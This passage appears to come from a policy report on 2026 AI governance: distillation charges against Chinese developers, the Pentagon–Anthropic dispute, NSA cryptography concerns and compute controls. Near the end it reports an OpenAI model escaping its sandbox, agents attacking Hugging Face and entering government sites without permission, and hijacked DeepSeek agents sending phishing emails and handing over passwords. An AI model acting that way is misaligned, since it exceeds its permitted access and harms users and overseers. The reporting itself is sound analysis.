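Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but the agencies' dates can't be right. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the American export order, Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about eighteen days when Moonshot released K3. That is long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but hardly long enough to make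 them the core of a model. These problems weaken the agencies' stronger claim about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, but they don't refute the general charge, which the developers had made independently.

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

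Chinese officials had been less combative in private. Reuters reported in November that American and Chinese officials had discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended it as standard practice and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

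Reuters found that the Chinese government, in its documents, encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not instruct companies to distil American models. This suggests that officials know about the practice but don't direct it. Either way, the government has little reason to forbid a technique that makes up for the chips China can't get or doesn't want to import.

### Did any rule make Moonshot remove the hacking data?

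In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the best models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work.

Three months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further with much more compute, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. This time it removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without this filtering scored 90.5 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and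 says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of a possible 57.5 points). The model Moonshot published was still much better at hacking than its last one.

Filtering training data suits open weights better than training a model to refuse, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing, while restoring a missing skill requires finding the right data and teaching it. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This does limit what Moonshot can release, but the limit rises each time a closed American model gets better at hacking, so Moonshot can then publish a more dangerous model and still meet its aim.

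No Chinese rule in force appears to have required the filtering. Registration doesn't include a test for hacking ability. The Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general-purpose model hardly fits that description.

However, two ministries had published a draft rule on 16 October, eight days before the announcement. It lists technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, including 23 AI technologies, some of them related to large models and computing clusters, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. It would also ban exports of models trained on sensitive national data and of some designs for stacked AI chips,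 according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft is unlikely to have caused the filtering. Moonshot had to train two versions to make its comparison, and it could hardly have done that in eight days. However, the company may have known about the draft in advance, since Chinese officials often consult industry before publishing one. It also had reasons unrelated to Chinese law: foreign testers had just criticised its safeguards, American agencies had accused it of distillation, and it wants customers abroad.

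Even in its final form, the list might not stop a release like this one. Xinhua reports an exemption for AI technology that has already become public through open source. The exemption makes sense for old models, which nobody can withdraw, but its effect on new models depends on whether officials count first publication as an export. If they don't, a developer could avoid the controls by making its model open source.

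China's ministries have treated customers who only use a model more carefully than the American government did in June. Their draft leaves some digital services outside the controls on exporting large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Some transfers have required advance registration since 16 October. The comment period for the rest of the draft closed on 15 November.

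### Does state direction make strict duties easier?

China arguably does join control of compute to duties on its AI companies. The government required chatbots to be registered within a few months of ChatGPT's success, and hundreds of companies have complied. No developer could realistically defeat such a rule in court or run a public campaign against it. The regulator that accepts chatbots for registration has also told companies which chips not to buy, so it could deny a developer both customers and compute. If the leadership gave hacking or pathogens the attention it gives separatism, it could make testing for those risks compulsory faster than Congress or the European Parliament could.

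The case against this starts with officials' record of favouring growth when it conflicted with safety or control. The first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate. By July, after complaints that no chatbot could do this, the final text required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted research and internal use. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Local officials who hand out vouchers and cheap electricity want busy data centres and Chinese chips, and a test that delayed their best companies would work against both.

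Self-reliance can also divert effort from safety. An engineering team that spends months making its training software work on Huawei's chips has less time to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. And if officials regard Moonshot or DeepSeek as proof that American controls have failed, they will be reluctant to hold back that company's next model.

The second argument explains the current rules better. China has been able to impose duties on AI companies all along. Registration is strict where the Communist Party cares most, and companies accept the delays it causes. So far, dangerous AI capabilities are covered only by advice, voluntary commitments and a draft list of banned exports. That could change quickly after a serious incident, because the procedure, the officials and the means of punishment already exist. The H200 import approvals would be an easy place to start, because officials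 already ask companies why they want the chips and could also ask how they will test the models they train on them.

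## Can a government make a developer change its own safety limits or its research?

The Chinese government can withhold chips and customers from a developer that displeases it. The American government has fewer such powers at home, but in 2026 it twice tried to change developers' own choices. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Later in the year, according to press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research that might help to break encryption.

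### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Pentagon threatened, among other things, to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. Three of its powers could affect AI developers.

If the Pentagon placed a priority order with Cedar, the invented developer, for a month's use of its model, Cedar would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. The Pentagon would still pay, and the Act would protect Cedar from liability to those customers for delays the order caused.

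Allocation lets officials decide how a company divides its materials, services or facilities. For example, they could tell a cloud company to reserve a third of its chips for defence work. The president can control a whole civilian market this way only after finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the market. Advanced chips might well meet both conditions.

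The Act also lets officials require companies to hand over records and answer questions about their business. President Biden used this power in 2023 to require companies to report large training runs.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority or allocation order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives could go to prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

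The Pentagon could probably use a priority order to get the ordinary version of a model ahead of other customers. It is much less clear whether the Act can force a company to change its terms of use or the model itself, and no court has decided the question.

Suppose Cedar's contract forbids surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon orders the same model without that clause. The government could argue that it is buying an existing product, and that the Act would be useless if suppliers could attach any condition they liked. Cedar could point to the Commerce Department's regulations on priority orders, which let a supplier turn away a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Lawyers could dispute whether that phrase covers limits on use or only matters like price. The government has an advantage because the Commerce Department wrote the regulations and can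 direct a supplier to accept the order anyway.

An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which car companies don't normally sell, but the company had already started preparing to make them. Cedar could also argue that the First Amendment stops the government from dictating what its model tells people. If Cedar already made special versions for the military, though, a further change would look more like an ordinary customer request. On balance, the government's case is plausible for contract terms but weak for retraining.

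### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship with Anthropic broke down, mostly from undisputed facts. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

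That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift most of the restrictions but refused to lift those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he was also worried about the law, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address. A better model might remove the concern about weapons but would make the one about surveillance worse.

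Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the model was running on military systems. An order under the Defense Production Act would therefore have changed a contract, and it might have required no work from Anthropic's engineers.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since using the Act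 would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would have treated it as a danger.

Amodei refused publicly two days later. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He had dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act, at least for the time being.

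The Pentagon then kept negotiating. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explained that the Pentagon had used two statutes, and that challenges to them go to different courts. One is a defence procurement law that lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March.

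| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Defence procurement law | Blocked the designation and the wider ban until a final decision |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | 2018 Act | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Defence procurement law | Struck down the designation and the wider ban |
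| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 Act | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The procurement law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do that. By then the government had retreated from Michael's claim that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

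The remaining question was trust, and here the government had some real evidence. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic meant this as a concession, but an officer would understandably dislike having to call a software company during an attack. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and the government did not show that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

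The government's lawyer warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lawfare describes a related worry, that Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into its products to reflect its own view of morality.

Two of the three judges accepted much of this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a risk covered by the law. He noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

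Differences between the statutes explain part of this. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" will interfere with a product, so the government doesn't have to show that Anthropic is an adversary. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth and the ban on unrelated business, which were much broader than the designation before the D.C. Circuit. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive, which differences in wording can't explain. Lin's account fits the evidence better in one important respect. The department called itself "very close" to a contract with Anthropic, which it would hardly have done if it truly feared sabotage, and by April the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model.

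### Is the dispute settled?

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case against the Department of War, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

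The government's victory could be overturned, and so could Lin's rulings against it. The government appealed against her March order within a week, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against her August ruling too.

Until a higher court rules otherwise, the military and its contractors can't use Claude for work that the 2018 Act covers. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for unrelated work. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that even under her ruling the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Anthropic has kept its two limits but has lost the Pentagon, the customer to whom they mattered most.

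### "Reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable"

Meanwhile, the White House told the same security agencies to use more AI. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on wide access to frontier models, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, also requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law and government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

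This duty falls on agencies, not developers, but an agency can pass it on through its contracts. For example, a contract could require a developer to show how often its model ignores an instruction, or to supply a version that operators can stop mid-task.

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute could cite the memorandum. If "reliable" means that a system must do its job without unacceptable errors, the requirement supports Amodei's refusal to supply Claude for autonomous weapons. If "controllable" means that the government must be in control, it supports Hegseth's demand for a model without a supplier's conditions. A model can be controllable without being reliable, since a weapon that obeys every order may still misidentify its targets.

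The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. The help could include technical support, joint testing and sharing information about threats. Developers should want this help, because few companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone. It would also give the agencies a closer view of the places where developers train their models.

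### The request to pause cryptography research

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. The widely used RSA system, for instance, multiplies two large prime numbers, and anyone who could recover those primes from the result could read the messages. For several years governments have been urging organisations to move to "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics that should also resist future quantum computers.

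In 2026 AI developers found that their models might weaken older encryption systems sooner than anyone had planned for. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the underlying mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

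The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA has since disputed these reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has published its wording.

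The companies didn't confirm or deny it either, and they announced no pause in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. They said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they won't publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

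The companies seem to have partly accepted what the NSA reportedly wanted. Restricting access resembles the small team, but they defended the research itself. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written in Fortune that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers also learn to trust a system by watching it survive attacks. If the most capable attackers stop trying, everyone else may keep trusting a weak system.

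There is still a reasonable case for a short pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the research, and a pause would mean there are no new findings to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption until the first half of 2027, and a small hospital may take much longer. A pause is useful if defenders can finish most of that work before a rival finds the same weakness, but it achieves very little if a rival is only three months behind.

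If breaking the encryption takes an enormous number of chips, export controls may delay a rival that has already worked out the method. But a rival can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so even a successful pause wouldn't protect old secrets that still matter.

The NSA has a conflict of interest in judging these questions, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. But in early December it warned the public and gave organisations specific advice on changing their encryption, which is good evidence that it wasn't simply trying to keep the discovery for itself.

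VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check the claim or learn what was wrong with them. If he is right, the review under Executive Order 14409 is much less voluntary than its text suggests.

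### Looser limits and tighter ones

Officials justified both interventions by national security, but the interventions pushed developers in opposite directions. A state that sees AI as a security resource wants its own forces to have as much of it as possible and its rivals to have as little. Pursuing those aims makes a model safer for everyone else in some cases but not in others. A limit on autonomous weapons restricts what the state's own forces can use, while a pause on code-breaking, like the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, helps keep AI capabilities from rivals.

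The government also used very different means in the two cases. Against Anthropic, it used public threats, a formal designation and a ban on doing business. Anthropic could challenge these actions in court, where judges made the government produce its evidence. For the cryptography research, the government reportedly made a private request, so there was no order to appeal and no published reasoning. The companies may well have preferred this, but outsiders who think the request was too weak or too strong have nothing to examine.

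### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The D.C. Circuit's majority made a calmer version of this argument, saying that the president and the secretary must balance the risks of a new technology. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary or cut the budget, but voters can't remove Amodei. A company that makes missiles doesn't choose their targets. If every AI supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for what, and a supplier might add another condition in the middle of a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical technology takes the business and keeps control over lawful uses.

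This is a strong argument about who commands the armed forces, but it doesn't show that a particular company must help with everything they do. Anthropic refused to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, but it never claimed that it could forbid the Pentagon to build them, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. As an analysis in Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

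A developer also knows things about its model that its customers don't. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, an order to drop the contract term would transfer the decision to someone with less information without making Claude any more reliable. The Pentagon reduces this problem by testing models itself before using them, but those tests can't cover every situation in which a weapon will be used.

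"All lawful uses" also protects less than it seems to. The executive branch usually decides for itself what is lawful, at least at first, and much of its surveillance is secret. Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind what AI can do. The argument that elected government should decide supports action by Congress at least as well as it supports Hegseth, because Congress could limit AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in ways that would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

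The company's freedom to refuse is easiest to defend when the government has alternatives. According to Hegseth, it had several in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its own. If only one developer had a model that could stop an attack under way, its refusal would come close to a veto. A narrow order under the Defense Production Act might then be justified, with payment, a time limit and court review, and it would stop short of the state ownership that some people propose. Nothing in the published record suggests that the Pentagon depended on a single developer in this way.

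A developer's freedom to refuse uses it considers unsafe doesn't entitle it to do any research it likes. When Anthropic declines a contract, it mainly affects a customer that can go elsewhere. But a laboratory that finds a way to break common encryption and fails to guard it harms banks, patients and governments that had no say. The state therefore has a stronger case for restraining dangerous research than for compelling a company to supply such uses. Yet in 2026 the American government used much more force to compel supply than to restrain dangerous research.

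## Does state control of compute make developers more careful?

Supporters of compute controls say that holding back rivals gives the leading developers time to work on safety, that conditions on chips keep data centres and model weights secure, and that strict legal duties make developers behave better. Critics reply that controls speed up a race and end cooperation on safety. No government has tested these causal claims by imposing its rules on half its developers and comparing them with the rest, so anyone judging the claims has to estimate what would have happened without the controls.

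### How far behind are Chinese models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days before the publication of a model's weights a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since.

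Other trackers use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks a model can finish. CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks. The British AI Security Institute and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking.

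| Tracker | Models behind the frontier | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
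| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. They still roughly indicate the gap between the two countries, because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. None of the figures covers unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

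The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and two of them weren't public. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train for a published test, sometimes without meaning to, because its questions end up in their training data. The longer estimates therefore deserve more weight, though CAISI's estimate is from April, before the release of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

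Eight months may not sound like much. CAISI's method shows what it means in practice. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

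### How much of the gap comes from chip controls?

Without the controls, Chinese developers would have bought many more American chips, and the gap would probably be smaller, though it is much harder to say by how much.

The American lead does not seem to have grown steadily since the first chip controls in October 2022, which suggests that chips don't decide everything. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the best closed models didn't pull further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their developers have. In hacking, the gap between open and closed models narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to the AI Security Institute. However, *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest overall gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

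Amazon has plenty of chips, yet Raschka finds that its open model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when the weights came out on 1 December, nearly three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have had other priorities, but American export law didn't hold it back.

The controls have also leaked. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s in one data centre, running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would reach the Californian threshold in

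10^26 ÷ (140,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 × 10^6 seconds,

or about three weeks. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so no single developer is likely to have had that many. But an estimate whose top end is dozens of times its bottom end gives officials little idea of how well the controls work.

Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad without a licence until 19 November 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before that date, so every estimate in the table describes a period when unlicensed renting was still allowed. Distillation also helped these developers.

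The controls may matter more later. Interconnects argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. A company that turns away subscribers because it lacks chips, as Moonshot did, loses revenue it could have spent on its next model. For now, the controls have probably lengthened the American lead, but nobody can say with confidence whether they added two weeks or four months.

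### Did developers use their lead for safety?

Extra time helps only if developers use it, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down.

OpenAI was the first developer to slow down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

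OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later explained that the pause also covered evaluations of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

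Anthropic's delay was different because no accident had prompted it. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The main aims stated in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) are to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown.

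No chip licence or compute threshold required the companies to make these decisions, although political pressure was growing. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

The companies may have had less flattering reasons to pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A training pause can free chips for paying customers. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Neither suspicion is backed by evidence, and a company that faked a public safety delay would be taking a large risk with its own staff, but outsiders can't yet rule either out.

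*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

That number measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worth more than three days. And if the delay really slows progress so little, other companies have less excuse for not doing the same.

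Lifland's group expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one. The table shows the group's median estimates of how long this would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

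Both rows assume that a developer keeps waiting at each improvement. The second also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027, which is generous. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single date.

Chip controls do little about the rivals that worry these companies most. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, while their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An export rule can slow Moonshot, but it leaves OpenAI free to overtake Anthropic during a six-week delay. This is presumably why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. Siddiqui says such a pause may be hard to agree on. Lifland's group favours limiting how much compute any company may use for AI research, which would address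 the problem because the limit would apply to all domestic rivals at once.

How much the lead over China helps also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without stopping development. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and no plausible chip control could produce a lead that long. A few extra months may be valuable if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, they would mainly give time to negotiate with China.

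OpenAI would almost certainly have paused even without chip controls, because it was reacting to its own models' behaviour. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he might have been less willing to wait if Chinese models had been level with Anthropic's. He also has a commercial interest in restrictions on competitors, which is a reason to treat his support for export controls with some care. The record of 2026 is consistent with the idea that a lead makes caution easier, but it doesn't show that export controls caused any of the caution.

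### Have conditions on chips improved security?

To test whether licence conditions improve security, someone would have to attack similar data centres with and without such conditions, or compare how often thieves succeed at each. The conditions for G42 and Humain are also secret, which makes their effect even harder to test.

Criminal cases show that chips can be diverted before they reach any guarded site. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be around 5,000 chips, or less than 4 per cent of CNAS's middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. The case shows that investigators can catch large smugglers, but not how many they miss. A rise in prosecutions could mean either better policing or more smuggling.

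Chip conditions hardly address the kind of security failures OpenAI had in 2026. Its agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's tests, and later got into government websites without permission. Fences, guards and a list of remote users protect a data centre from intruders, but they do much less to contain a model, because containment depends on how the developer builds and monitors its test environment.

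Anthropic's delay is also relevant. In late 2026 the company, a leading developer whose model weights are arguably the most worth stealing, decided that its weight protection wasn't good enough for its next model. It set the standard and the deadline itself, and no chip licence had required this, since export rules don't cover domestic training.

Without the conditions, most data centres would still have guards, since a building full of AI chips is worth billions of dollars and its customers want their data protected. The conditions probably add most by requiring precautions that operators have no business reason to take, such as checking who is really logging in. This conclusion rests on operators' incentives, which are much weaker evidence than a set of failed break-ins would be.

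### Do developers under stricter duties behave better?

China requires chatbots to be registered, and American federal law has no equivalent. If stricter duties generally produced safer models, Chinese models should have better safeguards than American ones.

State control of compute had not made DeepSeek more careful than American developers by September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents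 sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

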